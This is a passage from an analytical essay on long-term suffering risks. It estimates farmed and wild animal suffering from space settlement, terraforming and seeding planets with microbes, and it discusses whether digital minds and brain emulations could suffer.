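Other projects are at an earlier stage. SpaceGenFish, led by Spain's Institute of Marine Sciences, plans to keep fish on the International Space Station for 15 days. ICM-CSIC's *SpaceGenFish will study aquaculture to produce fresh food for long-duration space missions* (2025) reported that the launch was less than a year away, though the date was not final. In Japan, researchers put young kuruma shrimp in a chamber that spins about 130 times a minute, so that the animals cannot tell which way is down. Tomaswick's *Scientists are Teaching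 Shrimp to Eat in Microgravity for Future Moon Bases* (2026) reports that the shrimp clung to a plastic net and ate only the pellets that drifted in front of their mouths. Brine shrimp that spent four days in the chamber fed on algae and grew.

Insects may be the best candidates because they need very little room, can eat leftover plant material and produce fertiliser, as SLU's *Insects could provide comfort for future space travellers* (2025) points out. The European Space Agency (ESA) is interested in crickets and mealworms, but its *Insects on the space menu* (2025) notes that many of the experiments are old and short. One ESA team is looking at insects as food for settlers as well as astronauts, according to the agency's *Potential of Insects as Nutritional Food in Spaceflight*. A system that grew vegetables and mushrooms and also kept insects for astronauts to eat won the $750,000 grand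 prize in a NASA food competition, but the version its makers are building for a commercial space station grows only plants.

There are also alternatives to farming animals. ESA's *Protein Out of Thin Air* (2025) announced a project to make protein in orbit with bacteria that live on hydrogen. The animal projects so far aim to feed crews of a few people, and none of them commits a later city to farming animals. But a settlement that already has tanks, breeding stock and trained staff will find it easier to build more tanks than to switch to another source of protein.

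### An estimate for the far future

A 2022 estimate of the expected number of farmed animals in the future multiplies three quantities. The first is the number of animals that farms kill per human lifetime. Around 2017, farms killed at least 172 billion vertebrates and 1.26 trillion invertebrates a year for 7.6 billion people, or about 1,600 vertebrates and 12,000 invertebrates per person over an average life of 72 years. The second is a guess at the share of this farming that will survive. The third is the expected number of human lives, which already allows for the chance that people never settle the region in question.

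| Settled region | Expected human lives | Surviving share, vertebrates | Farmed vertebrates | Surviving share, invertebrates | Farmed invertebrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 15% | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 50% | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Solar System | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 8 × 10²⁶ | 10% | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10³⁴ | 0.5% | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2.5% | 7.5 × 10³⁶ |
| Reachable universe | 5 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.05% | 4 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.5% | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |

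The original gives 8 × 10²⁷ vertebrates for the Solar System, but its own inputs give a tenth of that (1,600 × 1% × 5 × 10²⁵ = 8 × 10²⁶). The other seven results are correct. The numbers of human lives are all within a factor of about 40 of Newberry's figures for people with biological bodies, so they belong to the same range of scales and are open to the same doubts.

The surviving shares, each the product of two guesses, are the weakest part of the estimate. For vertebrates in the Solar System, the estimate gives a 10% chance that settlers farm a tenth as many animals per person as people do today, which makes the surviving share 1%. It treats every other possibility as no farming. Adding a 1% chance that settlers farm as many animals per person as people do today, for example, would add another 1% and double the result.

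To find how small the share would have to be before farms in the Solar System stopped being an s-risk, we need to compare the suffering on them with all past suffering on Earth, which is Sotala and Gloor's yardstick. Browning and Veit estimate that the oceans hold about 10¹⁵ vertebrates. If the oceans have held that many for half a billion years, wild vertebrates have lived about 5 × 10²³ years in total. Farms today keep roughly one vertebrate alive for every one they slaughter in a year, so each slaughtered animal represents about one year of life on a farm.

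| Share of today's vertebrate farming that survives | Vertebrates farmed in the Solar System | Compared with all past vertebrate life on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 × 10²⁸ | 160,000 times as much |
| 10% | 8 × 10²⁷ | 16,000 times as much |
| 1% | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 times as much |
| 0.01% | 8 × 10²⁴ | 16 times as much |
| 0.0001% | 8 × 10²² | about a sixth as much |

This estimate is very rough. It treats a year on a farm as no worse than a year in the wild, though many people would say that a year in a shed is much worse for a chicken. Still, the expected total could exceed the past total even if farming survived on a far smaller scale than today's. It vastly exceeds the past total at a share of 1%, but falls short at one in a million. If farming stayed on Earth, the 2.6 × 10¹⁶ vertebrates would be negligible by comparison.

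### Will people stop farming animals?

There is a good argument that the share will fall to almost nothing. People who buy cheap chicken don't want the bird to suffer, but the easiest way to get food they like involves suffering. As technology improves, the easiest way to do most jobs will probably not require anything that can feel. An animal uses much of its feed to move about and to grow bones and a brain, and hardly anybody wants to pay for those. Trucks replaced mules because they were better at the job, and the beating of mules ended along with the work. Some people also pay extra for food because of how the animals were treated, and almost all of them are paying for better treatment.

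The efficiency argument against farming animals should be stronger in space, where settlers would have to build and light every hectare that grows feed. But it applies much better to cows than to the animals that space agencies are studying. A chicken needs 1.7 to 2 kg of feed for each kilogram it gains, and some fish and insects need less than 1 kg because their bodies contain more water than the feed does. All these animals still eat more calories than they provide. But they may make a settlement more efficient if they eat stalks, droppings and other waste that people can't eat.

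The closest substitute for farmed meat is cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells, but it is far from replacing farms. According to *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* (2026), nobody has a workable technical plan for making the full range of animal products this way, and doing so would probably require much cheaper factories, equipment and raw materials. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that factory farms may spread beyond Earth. He points out that several US states have banned cultivated meat, and that most people in the US and Britain say they would try it but only about 13% would prefer it to ordinary meat. He admits that surveys about a product few people have tasted are weak evidence.

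Bentham's Bulldog guesses that there is an 80% chance that somebody develops good cultivated meat and a 70% chance that it then displaces factory farms, or 56% overall. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts the 80% but lowers the second number to 40%, which gives 32%. Its estimate is for cultivated meat becoming the majority of meat, which could still leave farms with almost half the market. Neither estimate is precise enough to rely on, but the reasons for the lower one are worth taking seriously.

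Whatever makes cultivated meat cheap will probably make farming cheaper too. Breeders have already doubled the growth rate of chickens since the 1950s, and farmers are beginning to use cameras and machine learning to spot disease early and keep more animals in the same space. When both products are very cheap, a small difference in price stops mattering. If a millionaire could eat ordinary meat for a year for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25, he would choose whichever he liked better. According to *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Lewis Bollard, an experienced campaigner for farmed animals, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that technology may make farming more intensive and that even excellent substitutes will meet cultural and political resistance.

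People also pay for things because they are traditional or natural. Silk is one of the least efficient fibres to make, yet production has grown as people have become richer. Someone who likes the idea of a cow in a meadow may prefer its meat to an identical steak grown in a vat. This taste could persist in space, especially among settlers who want to live as their ancestors did on Earth.

Besides food, people breed animals for research, fur and silk, and biotechnology companies are developing pigs whose organs surgeons could transplant into humans. People also keep fish as pets, and in 2018 China produced 5.35 billion ornamental fish, about four for each of its inhabitants. If there is a one-in-five chance that future people each buy one such fish a year, the expected number is about 14 per person's lifetime, or 0.9% of the 1,600 vertebrates that farms now kill per lifetime. That alone almost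 equals the whole share assumed for the Solar System in the estimate, though a fish in a decent aquarium may suffer much less than a chicken in a shed.

Historical evidence gives some support to both sides. Machines replaced working animals, and according to the argument from laziness, industry also made slavery unnecessary in much of the United States. Bentham's Bulldog, following the philosopher William MacAskill, replies that slavery was still profitable and growing when Britain abolished it, and that the government spent about 40% of its annual budget compensating the owners. If so, moral campaigns mattered more than efficiency, and another one may not succeed.

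If animal farming survives, farms might treat their animals well, but rising incomes may not be enough to bring this about, because decent conditions already cost a tiny share of income. Eggs account for about 0.1% of the world's income, and producing them without cages costs perhaps 20 to 40% more, so ending cages everywhere would cost a few hundredths of a per cent of that income. Even rich countries have not finished doing so after more than two decades of campaigns. Scarcity in space may not lead to better care either, though some people hope it will. It would make settlers careful with feed and keen to keep animals alive until slaughter, but factory farms already do both.

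The efficiency argument makes it likely that farming per person will shrink a lot, particularly for large animals. It doesn't show that a share of 1% is too high, and it supports a share as low as one in a million only if substitutes replace animal products almost everywhere and the other uses of animals end too.

### Planets, habitats and appetites

Many descriptions of farms in space imagine them on planets. Bentham's Bulldog calculates that farms like Earth's on a thousand worlds would kill about 80 trillion land animals a year. For the reachable universe, he estimates 8 × 10⁴⁶ deaths in total, assuming 10²¹ stars with a thousand planets each, some of them artificial, and farms that last a trillion years. He does not multiply this by the probability of the scenario, so the figure is the number of deaths if it happens, not an expected value.

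Planets catch so little of the Sun's light that their surfaces would be a tiny part of any large space civilisation. Leaving planets whole would also waste nearly all of their minerals, which settlers could use to build thousands of times as much living space. So whatever happens on Mars will hardly affect the total. Estimates of farmed animal numbers support this objection. Including fish, a thousand worlds like Earth would have about 230 trillion farmed vertebrates alive at any time, only a quarter of the number of wild vertebrates in Earth's oceans today. Farms on those worlds would take about two billion years to match the vertebrate life that Earth has already seen.

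This rules out Martian farms as an s-risk, but not farms in open space. The estimate's 5 × 10²⁵ people could never fit on the planets of the Solar System, so most would have to live in artificial habitats, where O'Neill wanted to raise chickens and pigs. Early farms on the Moon or Mars would matter mainly as examples for the habitats' builders to follow or avoid.

A more serious problem for the estimate is that the inhabitants of space might not eat. A company that wants to mine Venus could make the planet habitable for human miners, or it could send robots that tolerate the heat and don't need food. If most of the minds in a large civilisation are digital, the number of farmed animals per mind will be close to zero. Laws, such as a requirement that companies employ people in space, might slow this change a little, but they would be very unlikely to produce a large human population across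 the Solar System.

Giving up superintelligence makes this escape less likely. In the discussion below *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, some people who work on AI safety say they expect biological humans to be a small minority once AI has transformed the world, even if things go well. In that case meat would be a minor matter. A world that gives up superintelligence is more likely to remain populated mainly by biological humans who want meat, and it would have to develop meat substitutes without superintelligence's help. Farmed animals may therefore account for a larger share of the suffering in the baseline than in futures with superintelligence, although a world that bans superintelligence could still fill with digital people through brain emulation.

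### If invertebrates feel little or nothing

Most animals in these forecasts are insects and shrimp, and nobody knows whether or how much they can suffer. Rethink Priorities thinks the chance that they are sentient is too large to ignore. Browning and Veit start with vertebrates because they may be the only animals people can reliably identify as sentient at present.

If invertebrates feel nothing, the forecast for 2033 drops from almost 6 trillion slaughtered animals to about 240 billion. The expected number in the Solar System falls by a factor of 76, from about 6 × 10²⁸ to 8 × 10²⁶. The s-risk would remain, because the comparison with Earth's past above counts only vertebrates. If invertebrates feel even a little, they could easily matter as much as vertebrates. With the estimate's numbers, the two groups' total suffering would be equal if the average invertebrate suffered about 1.3% as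 much as the average vertebrate, after allowing for the chance that invertebrates feel nothing.

Giving invertebrates full weight makes it harder for farms to count as an s-risk, because it also raises the total of past suffering that the farms would have to vastly exceed. Entomologists commonly put the number of insects alive at any one time at about 10¹⁹, so over 400 million years insects have lived about 4 × 10²⁷ years in total. The farmed invertebrates in the estimate would mostly live for weeks or months, and their lives would add up to roughly 10²⁸ years. That is only two or three times the past total for insects, and counting small marine crustaceans would raise the past total further. The farms would still be just as bad for the animals in them.

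The uncertainty affects which animals settlers should eat, if they eat any. Replacing the fish in the Lunar Hatch diet would take about 10 kg of insects per person per year. A mealworm weighs about 0.1 g, so a settler who switched would eat about 100,000 mealworms a year instead of 93 sea bass.

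## Spreading wild animals to other planets

Wild animals, unlike farmed ones, multiply without anyone breeding them. If settlers released a few on a planet with breathable air, there would soon be a great many, as Browning and Veit point out. People could also create wildlife from a distance by sending microbes to lifeless planets, where animals could eventually evolve. How much suffering either would cause depends partly on what life is like for animals in the wild.

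### Suffering in nature

If a pair of fish has 1,000 young and the population stays the same size, on average two of the young live to breed, and hunger, disease or predators kill the other 998. Many species have even more young. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) gives 200 to 6,000 eggs a season for trout and 6,000 to 20,000 for bullfrogs. Several philosophers conclude that suffering predominates in nature, because a typical animal dies painfully before it has had much time to enjoy anything.

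The number of deaths can mislead, though, because many eggs die before they can feel anything and many hatchlings don't live long. If the 998 live for a week on average and the two breeders for three years each, the 998 account for 19 of the family's 25 years of life. If they live for only a day, they account for less than 3 of about 9 years.

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a more general argument. His model treats enjoyment as a reward for animals that breed and suffering as a punishment for those that fail, and it assumes that both cost the body something, perhaps energy. Let *n* be the number of failures for each success, which is 499 for the fish. A cost C buys an amount of enjoyment E(C) or of suffering S(C), with diminishing returns. Natural selection favours the biggest difference between how success and failure feel for a given total cost, which requires

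S′(C_S) = *n* E′(C_E).

A species uses resources on suffering *n* times as often as on enjoyment, so the last unit used on suffering must produce *n* times as much of it as the last unit used on enjoyment does. With diminishing returns, one failure therefore involves less suffering than one success involves enjoyment. Ng thought that this difference could never make up for the larger number of failures, so total suffering would exceed total enjoyment.

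Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in that last step and withdrew the conclusion. The table applies their corrected model to the fish, using three formulas with diminishing returns.

| Feeling bought by a cost C | One success's enjoyment compared with one failure's suffering | Total balance |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/3) | 22 times as much | 22 times more suffering |
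| C^(1/2) | 499 times as much | Equal |
| C^(3/4) | 124 million times as much | 250,000 times more enjoyment |

Suffering predominates if returns diminish so quickly that even the square of the formula has diminishing returns, but nobody knows whether they do. Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic formula, because people perceive many things, such as differences in length, on a roughly logarithmic scale. Under this formula, suffering still may or may not predominate, but the balance shifts towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

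The correction removes an argument that suffering predominates in nature, but gives little support to the view that happiness does. The model may also be wrong about what feelings are for. If they evolved mainly to focus an animal's attention, for example, rates of success and failure would matter much less. But suffering does not have to predominate for there to be an s-risk. Enough planets like Earth would contain an astronomical amount of suffering even if most of their animals had good lives.

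### Terraforming

Terraforming means changing a planet's air, temperature and chemistry until life from Earth can survive there. Tomasik (2014) describes the usual plan, which starts with hardy microbes and continues with plants and perhaps eventually animals. He cites the terraforming researcher Martyn Fogg, who considers a Mars with animals "distant, although not impossible". The early stages would help settlers, since thicker air would block some radiation and reduce the need for pressure suits.

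Terraforming would take a lot of industry and time, but it doesn't obviously require superintelligence. Giving up superintelligence might even make it more likely. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* describes a few futures in which people might terraform planets on a large scale. In one of them, nobody ever builds superintelligence, perhaps because a world government forbids it, and biological humans spread slowly through the galaxy, which has roughly 300 million habitable planets.

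Spreading animals to other planets would amount to an s-risk if it produced a thousand times as much animal life as Earth has had in half a billion years. That would take about 500 copies of Earth that each lasted a billion years, or one in 600,000 of the habitable planets. Mars alone would fall far short. The number of planets needed does not depend on which animals can feel, because a copy of Earth would have the same mix of animals.

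The number of planets needed for an s-risk depends heavily on oceans. Earth's seas hold 10¹⁵ vertebrates, while Browning and Veit count only 10¹¹ on land, including farm animals. Planets with forests and grassland but no large seas might hold one ten-thousandth as many vertebrates as Earth, so it would take five million such planets to make an s-risk.

Tomasik (2011) notes in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that terraforming would probably take at least thousands of years, whereas digital minds as capable as people should arrive within a few hundred years and would not need breathable planets. Competition from digital minds is a bigger obstacle to terraforming than the delay. Relinquishment would weaken but not eliminate this competition, because brain emulation would remain legal. Large-scale terraforming is therefore likely only if biological people stay in charge and want to live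 on planets.

### Seeding planets with microbes

*Directed panspermia* is the deliberate seeding of other planets with microbes. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) describes the most detailed recent proposal, the Genesis project, which is designed for planets that stay habitable too briefly for complex life to evolve unaided. A small robotic craft would carry a database of genomes and a gene laboratory. After reaching the planet, it would make a suitable mix of bacteria and more complex single-celled organisms and drop them from orbit in tiny capsules, possibly over several centuries.

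The craft could be fairly modest because it would not need to travel fast. Gros (2019), in *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ*, proposes a probe of several tonnes that travels at 1,000 km/s, a three-hundredth of the speed of light. Lasers could push it directly or, in an array of around 100 megawatts, power its ion engines. To slow down, it would use a superconducting loop 50 km in radius and weighing only 1.5 tonnes, whose magnetic field would push against the thin gas between the stars. At this speed, the probe would take about 1,300 years to reach the nearest star and 30,000 to reach a planet 100 light years away.

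The craft would have to decide by itself whether to seed a planet, since consulting Earth could take centuries. It would not do so if it detected higher life from orbit. This requires a reliable specialised AI, but not a superintelligence. Building electronics that can repair themselves after thousands of years of exposure to cosmic rays may be harder.

Animals would take far longer to appear than the probe would take to arrive. They need oxygen, and on most planets rocks would absorb what the microbes produced. Gros thinks that oxygen could build up within 10 to 100 million years in the best cases, but that on most planets this would take a few billion years, if it happened at all. Animals might not follow soon after. On Earth, more than a billion years passed between the last common ancestor of all complex cells and the first great spread of animals, and nobody fully understands why.

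Some planets might already have oxygen before any life arrives. Many small, dim stars are much brighter when young, and their light can split a nearby planet's water into hydrogen, which escapes, and oxygen, which mostly stays. Gros suspects that this oxygen could prevent life from starting, since building a cell's components takes about 13 times as much energy where oxygen is present. The planet could then be sterile but habitable. Microbes from Earth would not have to make the oxygen themselves, but its pressure could reach several times that of Earth's whole atmosphere, which might be far too much for animals like today's.

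### Creating animals and helping them

The philosopher Gary David O'Brien argues against seeding other planets with life in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021). Part of his argument is that natural selection tends to produce scarcity and conflict, so sentient animals that evolved on a seeded planet would probably suffer much as animals do here. He therefore expects the overall value of the mission to be negative. The prediction that these animals would suffer is plausible, but the conclusion about overall value goes further than the evidence allows, since the balance of good and bad in the lives of Earth's own wild animals is uncertain.

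O'Brien's other argument, which does not depend on that balance, is that whoever creates a world of sentient animals has duties to them, just as parents have duties to the children they create. People who launch a probe can't fulfil these duties, because they will have been dead for perhaps a billion years when the first animals appear. In another paper, O'Brien argues that people who knowingly cause animals to exist become responsible for the harms those animals suffer and inflict, and that helping the animals is a matter of justice rather than charity.

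A common reply is that anyone who objects to creating wildlife should also want to destroy the wildlife on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an anonymous draft, answers by analogy that it is wrong to conceive a child one intends to abandon, but this does not make it right to kill orphans. The draft adds that people who wait can still seed planets later, but seeding may be impossible to undo.

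Tomasik thinks that spreading life is much easier than returning in later generations to help it. A capsule of microbes has to work only once, while a rescue mission would have to manage whole ecosystems for as long as they lasted. He adds that appreciably more planets may be able to support life than already have it, in which case people could create suffering on planets where there is none to relieve. Relinquishment probably makes this imbalance worse, because seeding needs only a simple probe, while looking after every fish in an ocean might take something close to a superintelligence.

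### Who would spread life, and would it work?

A small number of people want to seed the galaxy with life. Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010) introduces the Society for Life in Space, a group that hopes to spread life "throughout the Milky Way Galaxy and beyond" by seeding young planetary systems. Tomasik discusses Michael Mautner, whose "panbiotic ethics" aims to maximise the total mass of living things over time, measured in kilogram-years. Sivula makes a more cautious case for seeding, arguing that life may be rare, that Earth will stay habitable for only 1 to 3.5 billion more years, and that humanity might destroy itself before it can pass life on. He still advises against seeding for now, largely because of the suffering it might cause.

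A small group might manage to launch a few probes, since the 100 megawatts required is no more than a large data centre uses. But a few probes would not make an s-risk, because five conditions must be met before a probe leads to animals: the probe must arrive in working order, the planet must be lifeless and bound to stay so without the probe, the microbes must take hold, they must evolve into something that feels, and nobody may use or sterilise the planet in the meantime. If each condition had a one-in-three chance of being met, one probe in 243 would lead to a world with animals, and 500 such worlds would take about 120,000 probes.

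That would be an enormous programme. Gros expects at most a few dozen suitable planets within 100 light years, so most of the probes would have to travel more than a thousand light years, which would take over 300,000 years at the speed he proposes. Settlers could launch them from closer stars, but a civilisation that spread so far would probably find other uses for the planets. A single probe could still matter enormously if its microbes eventually evolved into a civilisation that settled the galaxy.

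Governments could also forbid seeding. The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and *Wild animal welfare in the far future* suggests lobbying to extend this protection to planets around other stars. Gros thinks that one of the main reasons for the existing rules, preserving alien life for scientists to study, barely applies to planets that no lander could reach for thousands of years. A ban would therefore probably need a different justification, such as the welfare of the animals. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* mentions a "kill switch" that could destroy the microbes if a planet turned out to be inhabited. This would be a poor safeguard against the evolution of animals, because mutations that broke the switch would give microbes an advantage and could arise at any point over a billion years.

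Settlers who live in artificial habitats may want parks instead of wilderness. In a park they could choose animals that have few young, treat the sick and limit births. The number of animals might also be modest. Suppose settlers captured a thousandth of the Sun's light and gave 1% of it to parks, with 10¹¹ vertebrates for each Earth's worth of light. The parks would hold about 2 × 10¹⁵ vertebrates at a time, and the total over five billion years would be only about 20 times all past vertebrate life. Parks would become an s-risk if settlers left the animals to fend for themselves and either used most of the Sun's light or built large seas.

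### How much wildlife adds to the baseline

Whether wild or farmed animals would contribute more depends on where people live. On a planet like Earth, wild vertebrates outnumber farmed ones by about 4,000 to one, so terraforming would mostly add wild animals. But even if people turned all 300 million habitable planets into copies of Earth for a billion years, wild vertebrates would live only about 3 × 10³² years in total. The earlier estimate of farming across the Milky Way, mostly in artificial habitats, was 2 × 10³⁵ farmed vertebrates, each living for roughly a year. If that estimate is even roughly right, wildlife on planets is a small part of the baseline.

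Spreading wild animals to other planets could still be an s-risk by itself. If there is a one in a thousand chance that people terraform 1% of the habitable planets and the ecosystems last a billion years, the expected amount of animal life is 6,000 times all that has existed so far. This requires biological people to settle other stars, prefer planets to space habitats and leave the animals mostly alone. If a government enforcing relinquishment banned interstellar travel, this part of the baseline would almost disappear.

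Seeding adds much less. A 1% chance of a programme that produces 500 worlds with animals, which is probably generous, gives an expected ten times all past animal life. Unlike terraforming, however, seeding could continue if humanity died out after launching the probes, and nobody from Earth would then be left to interfere with the planets before animals evolved.

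## Digital minds made without superintelligence

Digital minds could need far less room than animals, and an owner could double their number by copying a program onto more computers. A world without superintelligence could contain vast numbers of suffering digital minds if four conditions held:

- Computers can have experiences.
- Some of those experiences are unpleasant.
- The minds are cheap to copy and run, so there are very many of them.
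- Their owners don't know that they suffer, or don't care enough to stop it.

None of these conditions requires a machine smarter than people. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) explains why the first two are separate. Consciousness is the capacity for any subjective experience, such as seeing red, while sentience is the capacity for good or bad experiences. A computer that saw colours but had no good or bad experiences would be conscious but unable to suffer. The fourth condition is probably the easiest to meet. People keep billions of chickens in bad conditions even though a lame bird is visibly in trouble, and a program's suffering could be harder to notice because the program might behave exactly like one that felt nothing.

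### Can computation produce feeling?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that only living things can be conscious, a view that Fernandez and colleagues call biological essentialism. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to feel. Others suspect that feeling depends on metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, and computers have nothing like it.

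The usual reply is that simulating some processes really carries them out. A simulated calculator really does add, even though simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. The dispute is over whether feeling is more like addition or rain. In one well-known argument that it is like addition, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person behaves the same way throughout and keeps insisting that nothing has changed. If feeling required biology, it would have to fade or vanish along the way without the person noticing, which is hard to believe. A sceptic can accept this odd result or deny that a chip could do everything a living neuron does. Nobody knows how to settle the matter by experiment.

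If the sceptics are right that computers can't feel, digital minds add no suffering to the baseline, however many there are. But this view doesn't change the expected total much unless one is extremely confident in it. Someone who is 99% sure of it should divide the expected suffering from digital minds by a hundred, and estimates in this subject vary by far more than that.

### Learning from penalties

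AI systems below superintelligence might suffer during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something, a program scores the result, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Animals also learn from reward and punishment, and punishment hurts them. If low scores hurt AI systems too, there could already be a lot of suffering, because companies train systems this way on an enormous scale.

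The low score itself is poor evidence of pain, though. Suppose a robot makes *T* moves and loses a point whenever it hits a wall. If the engineers add 10 points to every move, the total for every possible course of action rises by 10*T*, so the best course stays the same. The robot now gets 9 points for a collision and 10 for any other move, so no move has a negative score. It would be strange if adding the same number to every score changed whether the robot suffers. With language models, it is also unclear when the pain would occur. The training program usually scores an answer after the model has finished writing it, then changes the model's parameters, and the model need not receive the score as input.

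A better version of the worry is about the internal states a system develops to score well. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collects arguments from 67 experts. Some noted that evolution shaped animal minds under pressures that training can imitate, such as complex surroundings and rare, delayed rewards. An agent under these pressures benefits from tracking whether things are going well or badly. A persistent internal state of "going badly" looks more like suffering than a negative score does, and unlike the score, it could continue after training.

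The behaviour of language models gives weak support to the idea that they can feel pain. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues told language models that the option worth the most points in a simple game would also cause them pain. Several models gave up points once the threatened pain was severe enough. But these models learn from text by people, who avoid pain and often write about it, so one would expect this behaviour whether or not the models feel anything. Two years and several generations of models ago, Fernandez and colleagues thought that AI systems were probably not conscious. They also stressed that there was no reliable test for consciousness, which is still true.

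### What the experts expect

Caviola and Saad ran their survey in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad asked them to count a computer system as a digital mind only if it had subjective experience and could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. For questions marked with an asterisk, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

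| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |
| Years from the first until digital minds match the welfare capacity of a million humans* | 2 |
| Of a billion humans* | 5 |
| Of a trillion humans* | 10 |
| Their net welfare ten years after the first, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive)* | 5 |

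"Welfare capacity" is how much a mind can benefit or be harmed, so a high figure does not imply that anyone is suffering. The participants leaned towards expecting digital lives to be good on balance, although a fifth of those who answered expected them to be bad. Even if digital lives were good on balance, there could still be a great deal of suffering. If digital minds had the welfare capacity of a trillion humans and 1% of that capacity were taken up by misery, that would be like ten billion miserable people, more than the population of the Earth.

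These numbers need a few large corrections before they apply to a world that has given up superintelligence. Some participants expected superhuman AI to speed up the production of chips and energy, so growth without it should be slower. Estimates of growth also varied enormously. The median time to reach a trillion humans' capacity was ten years, but the mean was about 500, even excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. The seven professional forecasters, who don't specialize in digital minds, gave a median of only 15% for 2040, compared with 50% for the AI specialists. Seven people is a tiny sample, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the dates.

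The participants thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of feeling in principle (88% versus 70%). But they gave machine learning a 50% chance of producing the first digital mind and brain simulation only 15%, mostly because companies are already spending heavily on machine learning.

### How far brain emulation has come

A brain emulation has to produce behavior through the same mechanisms as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory or report that there was none.

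To build an emulation, researchers need to record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after death, and combine the two in a working model. Mapping is the most advanced of these steps. In September 2026, a team that included Google and the Janelia research campus published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that it covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and imaged them with seven electron microscopes over a year. AI far short of superintelligence then assembled the images into a map.

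A map of a fly's neural wiring is still far from a working copy of the fly. In March 2026 the head of a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, apparently under the control of a simulated brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result. The simulated brain had about 140,000 simplified neurons, but it sent only a few commands, such as "turn" or "walk forward", to a virtual body that could already walk. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and learning, hormones and hunger were largely missing. The blog Preserving Hope, in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, objects that the brain could have been replaced by a three-line script that made the fly groom if there was dust, eat if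 there was sugar and otherwise walk.

A convincing video of an emulated mouse or person would not show that the emulation was faithful, or that it felt what the original would have felt. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment from August in which Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked very much like a real one.

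Work on mammals is much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. A model that learned only to predict such data would be a simulation in the sense above, and it is uncertain whether the project is feasible.

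Several steps remain:

- *Recording.* Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once and in enough detail to see each one fire. The closest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in a worm, usually too slowly to catch single signals. Recording a whole mammal's brain this way may stay out of reach, so researchers would have to learn to infer how neurons behave from their structure.
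- *Mapping.* Reconstructing a neuron costs about $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and the 86 billion of a human $8.6 trillion. The real price with today's methods would be higher, since mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled.
- *Chemistry.* Most maps leave out which molecules sit at each connection, and most models omit the chemicals that alter the activity of whole brain regions. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs.
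- *Testing.* The field has no agreed standard for deciding whether an emulation is faithful.

The missing chemistry includes chemicals that regulate mood and pain. The first emulations of mammals will probably get these chemicals wrong, and a mind with the wrong balance might be terrified or in agony for reasons its makers do not understand.

Superintelligence would presumably speed all this up, but giving it up would not make any of these steps impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A successful ban on more capable AI could draw more people into the field, because it would leave many engineers and investors looking for another route to artificial workers. Caviola and Saad collected reasons for expecting human-level AI before digital minds, one of which was that emulation could come first only if the world coordinated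 to stop machine learning from reaching human level.

### Workers that owners can copy

If brain emulation works, the first person to be emulated could be copied into a billion workers. A company that needed another lawyer would copy a good one and pay for the computer. As long as a copy earned more than it cost to run, somebody would have a reason to make another, and competition would push wages down towards the price of electricity and hardware. Employers would replace workers who insisted on long holidays with copies willing to work more.

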